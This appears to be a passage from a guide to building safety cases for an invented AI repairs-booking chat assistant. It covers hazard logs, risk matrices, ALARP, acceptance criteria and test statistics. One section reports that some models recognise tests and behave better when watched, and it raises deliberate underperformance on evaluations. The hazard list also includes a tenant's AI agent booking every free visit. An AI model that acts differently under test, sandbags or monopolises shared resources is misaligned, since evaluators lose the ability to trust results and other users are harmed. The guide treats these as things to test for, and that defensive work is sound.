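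The housing association could invite two call handlers from the repairs desk, a gas engineer, the technician who maintains the chat page and a tenant, with a facilitator who did not build the system. They would read parts 2 and 3 beforehand. The session could then run like this:

1. The facilitator picks one step of a conversation, such as the assistant's reply to the tenant's first message.
2. The group goes through a fixed set of prompts and asks "what if?" for each.
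3. For every answer, somebody has to say who would get hurt and how.
4. The group lists the causes, then the safeguards that act on each cause.
5. The group rates the risk twice, without the safeguards and with them.

The prompts below suit most chat systems:

| Prompt | Example for the repairs assistant |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | What if it tells a tenant that a dangerous boiler is safe? |
| Missing output | What if the reply leaves out the emergency number? |
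| Late output | What if the chat page hangs while a tenant waits for advice about a leak? |
| Over-reliance | What if a tenant who got good answers about taps trusts it about a fuse box? |
| Misuse | What if a tenant's own AI agent books every free visit? |
| Attack | What if someone gets into an officer's account and changes a telephone number in the guidance? |
| Unequal performance | What if it misses more emergencies when tenants write in limited English? |

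NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing, incorrect and delayed outputs among the hazards of AI note-taking software. It warns that users may unintentionally use a product beyond its purpose, and that the software may work less well for some accents and for people who speak English as a second language. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* also has teams consider functions that happen too early. IMDRF adds that people may see so many warnings that they stop noticing them. For example, if the emergency filter displays the gas number whenever a tenant types "smell", tenants with blocked drains will learn to ignore it.

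The group may have no sensible way to estimate the probability of an attack. According to IMDRF, security specialists often consider instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. An entry such as "Anyone with an officer's password could do this" is useful even without a number.

The group should record causes separately because a safeguard usually acts on only some of them. A tenant might not get the right telephone number because of unusual wording, because the model offered reassurance, or because the number is out of date. The emergency filter could help with the first two causes, but it would repeat an outdated number in every reply. If the log put all the causes in one box and all the safeguards in another, without linking them, the outdated number would appear to have a safeguard.

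### What the list has to establish

Potts and colleagues held a second workshop on the same day, using a more laborious method in which a team scores each way that a task can fail. It took six hours. The workshop had the same facilitators and task diagram, but five different participants with the same mix of jobs. The what-if session found 61 risks and the longer one found 72. Fewer than half of the risks in each list had a match in the other. The lists also had little overlap with what the service already knew from incident investigations, staff interviews and its governance board.

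A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. They catch two samples and count the fish that appear in both. With 30 matches, a generous figure here, the calculation is 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146 risks in total. Together, the two workshops would have found about 103 of these and missed about 43. This estimate is only indicative, because the workshops used methods that direct attention to different things, and matching the risks required judgement. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately on which risks were the same.

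In a safety case, developers can claim that their search for hazards was adequate for this system and that a reader can inspect how they carried it out, but nobody can honestly claim to have found every hazard.

How thorough hazard identification needs to be depends on the system. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, tells operators to choose techniques that provide enough depth of analysis. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* calls for depth proportionate to the project's complexity and significance. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results. After its workshop, the association could have a call handler read last year's emergency call records and note any call that no row in the log covers, to find what the workshop missed.

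The authors can let readers inspect the method by recording who attended each workshop, which prompts they used, and which suggestions they rejected and why. NHS Scotland has its authors list the date, purpose and number of attendees for each workshop. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks. Simply stating that they followed a standard would give readers less information, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that its own standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI.

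A short case can print only the most important rows and link to the full log. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of risk assessment around surgery, provides some support for this. It includes a what-if study that found 102 risks, where the top 20 recommendations were judged to cover about 75 per cent of the total estimated risk. That estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody mentioned.

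### Choosing safeguards in order

The best response to a hazard in the log is to remove it. Feakins and colleagues put elimination first and reduce likelihood or severity only when elimination is impossible. It usually makes sense to reduce likelihood before severity, because a safeguard that limits severity helps only after something has gone wrong.

The association has already removed one hazard by giving the assistant's account no permission to cancel visits. It could remove the hazard of missed emergencies only by replacing free text with a menu of buttons, and the workshop should consider that option before rejecting it. The emergency filter makes a missed emergency less likely. Checking new bookings promptly limits severity, since a leak that runs for one day does less damage than one that runs for three.

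People often choose the weaker safeguards first because they take less work. Adding a line to the system prompt takes a minute, whereas changing an account's permissions may require a request to the supplier. Recording each safeguard's type in the log lets readers see which hazards have only instructions and warnings against them.

### The risk matrix and its faults

A risk matrix is a grid that gives a rating for each combination of severity and likelihood. *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published list of generic hazards for health software, uses five levels of severity, five levels of likelihood, and ratings from 1 to 5, where 5 is unacceptable. The association's grid is smaller, and its bands are invented. Likelihood here means how often the harm occurs, which is lower than the rate at which the assistant makes the mistake.

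| Likelihood of harm | Minor: inconvenience or small repair costs | Serious: injury that needs treatment, or major damage | Severe: death or permanent injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than once a year | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional: once a year to once in ten years | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare: less than once in ten years | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the group thinks that, without safeguards, a missed emergency would kill or permanently injure someone about once in eight years. The harm is severe and its frequency is occasional, so the risk is rated high. If the safeguards reduce the frequency to once in fifty years, it becomes rare and the rating drops to medium.

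The bands are coarse, however, so a death once in eleven years and a death once in 10,000 years are both rated medium. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression" and shows that a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, suppose the association sets the line between minor and serious water damage at £1,000. A fault that causes £1,500 of damage once in nine years costs about £170 a year and is rated medium. One that causes £900 of damage nine times in ten years costs £810 a year and is rated low.

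Cox finds that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. They can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the pattern for a repairs desk. Matrices are still popular, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. Cox advises using them cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. A matrix is good enough for deciding which hazards to discuss first, but not for deciding that a system is safe.

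The likelihoods that go into it are a bigger problem for a new AI system, because they are mostly guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that historical data is lacking for advanced AI, that realistic test environments are impractical, and that the steps leading to harm depend on one another in ways that are hard to model. The association has some relevant data, since its call records show how many emergencies to expect, but it has no data on how often this assistant will miss one.

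IMDRF reports that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating how likely a failure is to cause harm. For the repairs assistant, this means assuming that it misses all 200 emergencies a year and asking what else would protect the tenants. The group might answer that most people who smell gas would telephone anyway, and that the page displays the emergency numbers. The assumption is far too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows how much the case relies on tenants' good sense.

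A simpler precaution is to consider severity before likelihood. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implicitly does this. A regulator with limited resources could estimate probabilities only for systems whose possible harm is severe enough. The association could do the same with the rows of its log, so that a hazard that could kill someone is not ranked last because of an optimistic guess about its likelihood.

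### Three kinds of acceptance criterion

**A numerical threshold** states a limit, such as one missed emergency a year. Aviation uses such targets. Anyone can compare a result with a number, but the same limit can look very different depending on the unit. If a system handles 40,000 conversations a year, 200 of them emergencies, one miss is 0.5 per cent of emergencies but only 0.0025 per cent of conversations, which sounds negligible. A system that misses one emergency a year on average has about a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one in any given year. Gasiola and colleagues note that harm can look improbable per interaction and still be probable over a year.

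A threshold also doesn't show who bears the risk. The assistant could stay within the limit even if every emergency it missed came from a tenant with limited English. Some harms are too rare to measure. The association hopes to see no deaths from its chat page in decades, so it can't set a useful limit on them. It sets the limit on missed emergencies instead, because it can count those.

**"No worse than what it replaces"** compares the new system with the old arrangement. HSE similarly requires a company that wants to depart from recognised good practice to show that its own measures are at least as effective. The comparison is easy to explain to tenants, and it avoids holding software to a standard that people never met.

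The comparison with the old arrangement fails if that arrangement was bad or if nobody measured it. Even with good figures, equal averages may hide a change in the pattern of mistakes. A tired call handler misses one call and gets the next one right, but the assistant may miss every message that uses a certain phrase until somebody notices. It could also miss fewer gas leaks and more electrical faults than the telephone line did, with the same total.

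**"As low as reasonably practicable"** (ALARP) is the main British approach to deciding whether an organisation should do more to reduce a workplace risk. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a further safeguard only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

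The association can use ALARP to settle the question about weekend bookings that part 3 left open. Suppose a check on Saturdays and Sundays would cost £6,000 a year and prevent damage and injuries that the association values at £4,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP a safeguard may be necessary even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE has no formula for when costs become grossly disproportionate, but it reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, which allow costs of up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. The weekend check would cost one and a half times its benefit, so the association should introduce it. Parts 2 and 3 must now say that an officer checks bookings every day.

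The weak point in this calculation is the £4,000 estimate of the benefit. If the true benefit is £2,000, the check costs three times as much as it is worth, and the association could refuse it under the lower factor but not the higher one. HSE expects organisations to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when using the analysis to argue against a safeguard. It also does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. A new technology may have no established good practice to start from, which leaves more to the judgement of the organisation that would have to pay for the safeguard.

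ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk by itself. A system could have every safeguard ALARP requires and still be too dangerous to release, so British regulators treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases a difficulty with frontier AI, where even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP would require every possible safeguard.

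The association can reasonably combine the three. It sets a numerical limit on missed emergencies and uses the telephone line to judge whether that limit is sensible. No hazard, including missed emergencies, may be rated high after safeguards, and a medium rating is tolerable only if the risk is ALARP.

### Fixing the criterion before the tests

In this invented example, the old telephone line misses 1 in 100 of the 200 emergencies each year, or two a year. The association sets the assistant's limit at half that, an average of one a year. The limit is stricter because the software can repeat a mistake and because the association knows much less about the assistant than about its call handlers.

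Suppose the tests then suggest that the assistant would miss three emergencies every two years, which is better than the telephone line but worse than the limit. If the association had not yet chosen a criterion, somebody would argue that "no worse than what it replaces" is an acceptable standard, and the assistant would pass. If the result were worse, somebody might suggest counting missed emergencies per conversation instead. Each argument could be sincere, but if the criterion could keep changing in this way, no result would ever stop the release.

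Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for providers choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits them. In one of their examples, a team that assigns zero probability to any event it has never observed has an incentive to collect less data, because it is then less likely to observe the event. They are writing about how companies classify systems under the AI Act, but a deployer that evaluates its own system has the same temptation.

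An early criterion is useful only if it is precise. The association should write down that a miss occurs when a tenant reports an emergency and the assistant's first reply does not contain the right emergency number. It should also say that "one a year" is a long-run average. A system exactly at the limit would miss two or more emergencies in roughly one year out of four, so a single year's count would not prove whether the system was within the limit.

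Feakins and colleagues say the people affected, such as users, should help decide how much residual risk is tolerable. The association could ask its tenants' panel about the limit, and the panel may well ask why the telephone line misses two. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, risk tolerances in AI often remain implicit in company policies and practices, where no such panel could question them. The association can still change the criterion later if it learns something new about the harm, but it should keep the old figure in the case, with the date and the reason for the change.

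### The hazard log for the repairs assistant

These are the five main rows, again with invented details. The person in the last column looks after the safeguards; accepting the remaining risk is a separate decision.

| Hazard and possible harm | Main causes | Safeguards | Risk before and after | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant misses an emergency. Explosion, carbon monoxide poisoning or electrocution. | Unusual wording; limited English; an out-of-date number. | Emergency and language filters; emergency numbers on the page; a monthly check of each number. | High, then medium | Repairs manager |
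| 2. It gives instructions for work on gas or mains electricity. Burns, poisoning or electric shock. | An honest question about a fuse; an error in the guidance; phrasing that the reply filter does not recognise. | Ban in the system prompt; reply filter; a gas engineer and an electrician review the guidance. | High, then medium | Building safety manager |
| 3. It books an urgent fault as a routine visit. Flooding or a fallen ceiling. | The tenant understates the fault; the assistant asks no follow-up question. | A repairs officer checks new bookings every day. | High, then medium | Repairs manager |
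| 4. A booking describes a live electrical fault as a minor job. The contractor gets a shock. | The assistant's summary omits a detail. | The booking includes the tenant's own words; the officer's daily check; contractors test circuits before starting. | High, then medium | Contracts manager |
| 5. A tenant's AI agent books every free visit. Other tenants wait longer. | The booking system sets no limit. | No more than two open visits per tenant. | Medium, then low | Digital services manager |

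Four rows end at medium risk, but they are not equally worrying. Only row 1 also has a numerical limit, because a missed emergency is the most dangerous failure and the association can count missed emergencies. Rows 3 and 4 both depend on the repairs officer's daily check, so their risks would rise together if nobody did it.

The ratings also need an explanation that a reader can challenge. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors record their assumptions, reasoning and possible biases, the quality of their evidence, and how far the estimate would move if an important assumption changed. For row 1, the note might read:

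> We rate severe harm as rare because we expect nine in ten tenants who smell gas to phone as well. This estimate comes from two call handlers, who speak only to tenants who phone. If the true figure is five in ten, severe harm becomes occasional and the risk rating returns to high.

A high rating would not meet the criterion, so the association now has a reason to find out how many of its tenants would phone.

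## Arguing from evidence to the claim

The limit from the hazard log is that the housing association's repairs assistant may miss an average of no more than one emergency a year. In part 5 of the case, the association has to give a sceptical reader good reason to believe that the assistant will stay within that limit. The association cannot observe a yearly average before release. It can collect test results, account settings and an engineer's opinion of the guidance pages, but none of these is about next year's tenants, so it has to explain why they are evidence of how many emergencies the assistant will miss next year.

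### Breaking the claim down

Safety cases usually break the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough that somebody could say what would prove it false. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two kinds of step. Decomposition turns a broad claim into several claims about its parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to examine. For example, testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they set it hacking exercises.

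For the repairs assistant, the upper levels might look like this, with invented details as before:

- Version 1 is acceptably safe for its intended use.
  - The log contains every significant hazard.
  - The risks are acceptable together, as well as one by one.
  - Each of the five hazards meets the acceptance criterion. For hazard 1, missed emergencies:
    - Tenants report no more than about 200 emergencies a year in the chat.
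    - The first reply contains the right number in at least 99.5 per cent of them.
    - Severe harm is rare enough to keep the risk rating below high.
    - No further safeguard is reasonably practicable.

The two lines directly below the top claim are easy to leave out because neither is about a particular hazard. Goemans and colleagues call such statements side-claims, and attach one to nearly every step, stating what must be true for it to work. Without the line about the combined risk, the writers would not have to address whether five tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one.

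The argument needs the line about 200 emergencies because the limit is a yearly count and a test can only measure a rate. If tenants report 300 emergencies a year because the chat is so convenient, a miss rate of 0.5 per cent produces an average of 1.5 misses a year, and the assistant breaks the limit even though its miss rate hasn't changed.

A good way to check a step is to assume that all the lower claims are true and look for a way the upper one could still be false. For example, the assistant might always include the right number but put it under two paragraphs of sympathy, below the edge of a phone screen. The miss rate would be zero, but the tenant still wouldn't see the number. The association therefore needs to add the claim that the number comes at the top of the reply, which it can support by inspecting the emergency filter.

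The argument must replace the claim about tenants' messages with a claim about test messages. The side-claim for this substitution is that the test messages resemble the tenants' messages, and much of the argument for hazard 1 depends on it.

### What a diagram adds

Safety engineers often draw these structures. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds the reasoning that connects it to the claims below, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that the writers have not yet supported. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules, including one that forbids loops so that no claim can support itself.

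The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which has only the three elements in its name. The safety consultancy Adelard developed CAE and presents it as a simple notation in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a third option, the claim tree, as a simplified version of GSN.

Some faults that prose can hide are easy to see in a diagram, such as a claim with no support or a single piece of evidence that supports half the case. In a diagram for the repairs assistant, arrows from hazards 3 and 4 would both lead to the repairs officer's daily check, so a reader would see at once that the case for both hazards depends on one person looking at a diary.

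But a neat diagram can contain a bad argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of what it depicts, and Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod loss criticised charts, some yards long, that had become an end in themselves. Diagrams are also optional. iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a catalogue entry for the international standard on assurance cases, says the standard does not require any particular graphical notation. For a case of a few pages, an indented list and some sentences of reasoning will usually do. A diagram becomes worth the trouble when the same evidence appears under several claims.

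### Six lines of argument

Most arguments for the safety of an AI system take one of a few forms. Buhl and colleagues group them by whether they appeal to an estimate of the risk, a comparison with another system, or a guideline. They adapted this grouping from European railways, where engineers may justify a risk in any of the three ways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on what an AI system can and will do. Someone who deploys a system bought from a supplier will probably need six lines of argument from these two sources, often more than one for the same hazard.

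The simplest argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. Under Clymer and colleagues' strict definition of this "inability", the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. To show this, a red team (people who try to make a system do harm) works out how someone could cause the harm and designs test tasks that the model would have to master first. The testers then train the model on those tasks, and it must still fail. Without this training, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or had just been prompted badly. The red team must also be about as inventive as the people it stands in for, which is hard to prove. The association cannot argue this way about bad advice, because a general-purpose language model can clearly write instructions for rewiring a socket.

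A safety case can argue that safeguards stop the harm. The claim that the assistant cannot cancel a visit is of this kind, because the booking account's permissions prevent cancellation, rather than any limit in the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a January 2026 study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes the same distinction for refusals. If a filter blocks an answer, the claim is about a control, but if the model declines by itself, the claim is about the model. The distinction affects what evidence the writer needs. For the permissions, inspecting the account is enough, and the conclusion follows by deduction. A filter that recognises emergencies will sometimes fail, so the association has to test it on messages that cover each cause in the hazard log and show that it is switched on in the version that goes into service.

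For medical questions, the association has only an instruction in the system prompt and the model's tendency to follow it. Clymer and colleagues call this a "trustworthiness" argument, meaning that the system could do the harm but reliably doesn't. They say good behaviour in tests may not last, because some inputs are too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear in use, and because the conditions of use may differ from those of the test. They expected developers to rely on inability first and to move on to safeguards and trustworthiness as models became more powerful. That has largely happened for cyberattacks, where the strongest models are now too capable for an inability argument to be plausible.

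Another option is to argue that the system does no worse than a baseline. The CSIRO study includes an example from government purchasing. Two people normally score each bid for a contract independently, and a pilot system replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. There is no correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers in each pair were. Across 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency was 3.0 per cent for two humans and 2.8 per cent for a human with the AI. The researchers had set a limit of 5 per cent and concluded that the AI reviewer could safely be adopted.

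These figures support less than that. If they are shares of bids, the gap between the pairs is less than half a bid in 200, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The study's general method applies the limit to the difference between the new system and the old one, but here the researchers applied it to the AI pair's own rate. An AI pair that was inconsistent 4.9 per cent of the time would have passed despite being clearly worse than the humans. The claim was also that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but the reported figures concern only consistency, and two reviewers can agree on an unfair score.

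A baseline also needs its own evidence. The association believes that its telephone line misses 1 emergency in 100. If that figure comes from 4 misses in 400 calls, the line's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. An assistant that missed 1 per cent might then miss about three times as many emergencies as the line, or fewer than half as many.

The CSIRO researchers found the same weakness in the 112 papers they reviewed, which were published or available by August 2025. Writers often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without saying how well the baseline had been assured or how much worse would be too much. Many also left out basic facts about their evidence, such as how recent it was, how much of the system's use it covered and whether it could be reproduced. At most a tenth of the papers connected their claims to monitoring after release.

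To argue that measured risk is below a limit, the association needs the limit itself, an event it can count, and an estimate of how far off the measurement might be. The hazard log already contains the limit and the definition of a missed emergency.

The remaining argument is that the system follows a recognised standard. *A Structured Approach* sets this out as two claims, that the system follows the standard and that no system that follows it poses an unacceptable risk. Writers usually document the first claim thoroughly and rely on the standard's reputation for the second. That may be reasonable for boiler wiring, where a standard reflects decades of accidents. It is much weaker for a chat assistant, because a standard for managing an AI project covers the project rather than the assistant. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that evidence about a process only indirectly supports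 a claim about a product, and that many readers find it unconvincing on its own.

### Evidence with no reasoning attached

The most common fault in part 5 is a claim followed by a link to a report, with no explanation of why the report supports the claim. The reader has to guess, and will often guess in the claim's favor. Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, found this fault in Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template. Their criticism is worth checking because the template is better than most safety arguments.

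The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which don't. The argument for conventional attacks has many steps. The developer identifies who might attack what, and how. It chooses hacking exercises that stand in for the real attack, compares the model's scores with those of people at different skill levels, and argues that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. At most steps, a side-claim gives the reason the step should hold.

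The branch for novel attacks has no such chain. Three items of evidence sit directly under the claim: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, it has a procedure for revising the safety case, and it can take the model offline quickly. This is the branch that Feakins and colleagues object to.

The objection is too strong as a point about notation. GSN allows evidence to attach directly to a claim, and Adelard makes the argument element in CAE optional when the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Every branch has to end with evidence under a claim, including the branches in the GSN example that Feakins and colleagues offer as an alternative.

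The claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and the evidence is that the developer would notice an attack and respond. The reasoning that connects them is far from obvious. It needs a premise such as "Novel attacks will develop slowly enough for the developer to detect them and withdraw the model before the harm becomes unacceptable." Once written out, this premise is easy to challenge. Some harms take only minutes, and a developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it.

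Goemans and colleagues knew this, and list as defeaters (specific reasons why a claim might be false) that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. However, they don't state the claim that these defeaters would undermine. They also describe the template as a proof of concept, and say that a full case would need to deal with the defeaters. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which summarises the work, the AI Security Institute considers the argument good for systems of low enough capability, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds.

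The lowest claim should state only what the evidence shows. For the repairs assistant, that would be "In the test in May, the first reply to each of 600 messages contained the right emergency number." Nobody could dispute that after reading the results. The association then has to write down the whole argument that leads from this claim to "the assistant misses no more than one emergency a year."

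### What a clean test can support

Even if the assistant handles all 600 messages correctly, its true miss rate could be above zero, because a system with a small fault can pass a test by luck. It is therefore useful to ask how high the miss rate could be before passing by luck became implausible.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of handling one message correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance of handling all *n* independent messages correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians often call a result implausible if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate, which is almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

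With no misses in 600 results, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. For 200 emergencies a year, that means at most about one miss a year, which just meets the criterion. The assistant's true miss rate may well be much lower, but this test cannot show that.

A single miss in the 600 messages would make the assistant fail the criterion. The observed miss rate would be only 0.17 per cent, or one miss every three years, but the upper bound would rise to about 0.8 per cent, or 1.6 misses a year. To meet the criterion, the association would have needed about 950 messages with one miss, or about 1,260 with two.

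Even a good system can fail this test. An assistant that misses 1 emergency in 1,000 is five times better than the limit requires, yet it has a 45 per cent chance of at least one miss in 600 messages. An association that wants a fair chance of passing should therefore plan a longer test from the start and decide how many misses it will allow.

The association should decide how many messages to test before it starts. Suppose it plans to stop at 600 if there are no misses, and to carry on to 950 if there is one. Each rule is sound on its own, but combining them gives the assistant two chances to pass, so an assistant exactly at the limit would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. A worse mistake is to add the missed phrase to the emergency filter and run the same 600 messages again. The second run will have no misses because the filter has been adjusted to fit those messages, so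 the association needs new messages after a repair.

### When the number fails

The formula gives 0.5 per cent whether or not its assumptions hold, but that figure is correct only if the 600 messages are a fair sample of what tenants will write, the messages are independent of one another, the grading is right, and the system tested is the one tenants will use.

A fair sample is the hardest of these to get. Suppose 20 of the 200 emergencies each year come from tenants with limited English, and the test contains none of their messages. If the assistant misses 1 in 10 of them, it will miss two emergencies a year, twice the limit, even if it made no mistakes in the test. Including their messages in proportion helps, but the test would then have only 60 of them. Catching all 60 would show only that the miss rate for this group is below about 5 per cent, so the assistant could still miss one of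 their emergencies a year, which is the whole limit. If the association wants to claim that the assistant works equally well for these tenants, it needs several hundred messages from that group alone.

The people who choose the messages can also skew the sample without meaning to. Goemans and colleagues worry that evaluators under commercial pressure will choose tasks that make a model look safe. A manager who wants the assistant to launch in June should probably not choose the test messages.

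Messages are not independent if the assistant is likely to get them right or wrong together. The association could easily produce 600 messages by taking 60 real ones and having a language model reword each ten times. But if the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the association has run only 60 trials, and the bound is 5 per cent, or ten missed emergencies a year. Sending the same message repeatedly has the same problem, because it shows whether the assistant is consistent but gives very little evidence about messages that nobody has tried.

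A person or a program also has to decide whether each reply was correct. To spot a missed emergency, the grader must check that the reply gives the right phone number, which depends on whether the tenant has described a gas leak or a live cable. If the grader catches only four in five of the assistant's misses, the 600 messages count as 480 and the bound rises to 1.25 misses a year. The association can measure how many misses the grader catches by hiding replies it knows to be faulty among the real ones and counting how many the grader finds. It should do this whether the grader is a person or a second language model.

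The system in the test must also match the one in service. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives test evidence from an earlier version of the software as an example of a subtle relevance problem. If the association changes the system prompt after the test, it no longer knows how the model behaves. It may be able to keep the evidence about the emergency filter, which works on the tenant's message before it reaches the model, but only if the testers recorded the filter's results separately.

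Even an identical system may behave differently in a test if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2024 this was mostly a prediction. Buhl and colleagues warned that systems might change their behaviour to pass evaluations, while Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. Since then, developers and outside testers have repeatedly found models whose written reasoning includes statements that a situation looks like a test, and some of these models behave better when they identify a situation as a test.

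An assistant for booking plumbers is unlikely to attempt elaborate deception, but the precautions are easy to take. Test messages should come through the ordinary chat page, with realistic names, addresses and open repairs, and be mixed with routine questions about taps. If 600 arrive in an hour from a tenant called Test User, the model could recognise the test and behave differently. The emergency filter can't do this if it only matches words and phrases, which is a good reason not to leave emergencies to the model alone.

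### Multiplying failure rates

The assistant has two ways to give a tenant the emergency number. The filter adds it when it detects an emergency, and the system prompt also tells the model to give it. Suppose a technician tests them separately and finds that the filter misses 2 per cent of emergencies and the model misses 5 per cent. If these failures are independent, both will miss 0.1 per cent of emergencies, or one every five years, which is well within the limit.

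The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, meaning that the model is no more likely to fail on messages that got past the filter than on any others. The correct formula is:

> chance that both fail = chance that the filter fails × chance that the model fails *when the filter has failed*

The last term is the model's failure rate on emergencies the filter misses, but the technician measured its failure rate on all emergencies. The four messages the filter misses each year are unusual ones, such as "funny smell by the cooker", "gaz w kuchni" or a single photograph of a boiler, and they are likely to confuse the model too. If the model fails on half of them, the association will miss two emergencies a year, which is ten times the figure from the multiplication and twice the limit.

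Odd wording is not the only thing that can defeat both safeguards. If the filter and the guidance pages take their telephone numbers from the same list, one outdated entry makes both wrong. An outage at the hosting company would also stop both from working.

The same reasoning applies to people. The association rated severe harm from a missed emergency as rare because its call handlers expect nine in ten tenants who smell gas to telephone as well. But multiplying the assistant's miss rate by one in ten would be wrong. A tenant who writes "funny smell by the cooker" may not have realised that it is gas, which would explain both why the assistant missed her message and why she didn't telephone. The share who telephone could therefore be far below nine in ten among tenants whose messages the assistant misses.

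The best solution is to test the safeguards together, which avoids the multiplication. When the 600 messages go through the complete system, the result already includes every case in which the filter and the model fail on the same message, so it needs no assumption about how their failures are related. Separate tests are still useful for finding which safeguard needs work, but they are a poor way to estimate the last term in the formula. The filter would miss only about 12 of the 600 messages, and only those 12 show how well the model works as a backup.

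### The argument for missed emergencies

With these points in mind, the association could write the following for hazard 1. The details are invented.

> We claim that the assistant will miss no more than one emergency a year on average. We tested the complete system, Version 1 with prompt 14 and all filters on, using 600 messages, each describing a different emergency that tenants reported by telephone in the past three years. Call records are in our staff's words, so we gave tenants who volunteered a short description of each fault and asked them to type what they would send. Nobody who worked on the filters or the prompt saw the messages before the test. Every first reply had the right number at the top. The two call handlers who graded the replies also found all 30 faulty ones we had hidden among them. No misses in 600 messages gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the miss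 rate, which is one miss a year at 200 emergencies a year. We tested the filter and the model together, so this figure does not assume that they fail independently. The argument depends on tenants in real emergencies writing much as our volunteers did, and on their reporting no more than 200 emergencies a year in the chat. It applies only to the version we tested. We rate the remaining risk as medium because we expect most tenants who smell gas to phone as well, though we have not measured how many would. We considered replacing free text with a menu of buttons, but a tenant who does not recognise a gas leak would press the wrong one. We found no other safeguard that was reasonably practicable.

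A reader can now disagree with something specific. A volunteer who has been given a description of the fault already knows that something is wrong and has time to spell correctly. A call handler might say that real tenants don't mention the smell of gas until the third line of a complaint about the cooker. The association could respond by having some volunteers type in a hurry, or by telling them only what they would see and smell.

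The other weak point is that the arithmetic leaves almost no margin. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises reviewers to ask how small changes in the evidence would affect an argument, and to have less confidence in a target that a system only just meets. The call handlers found all 30 hidden faults, but by the same rule of 3/*n*, this shows only that they overlook fewer than about 10 per cent of faulty replies. If they do overlook 10 per cent, the 600 messages count as only 540, the bound rises to 1.1 misses a year and the assistant no longer meets the criterion. Another 100 clean messages, taken from a fourth year of calls, would cover that possibility.

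## Recording doubts, accepting residual risk and signing off

The people who wrote the argument about missed emergencies work for the housing association, and most of them would like the repairs assistant to be released. In part 6, they have to list the reasons they might be wrong. Somebody with the authority to stop the release then decides whether the association can accept the remaining risk.

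### The objection that authors find what they look for

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the main objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People are prone to confirmation bias, which means they tend to look for evidence that fits what they believe or want to show, and to read unclear evidence in its favour. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson wants safety analysis to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe, because an engineer with that job would look in other places and might read the same test report differently.

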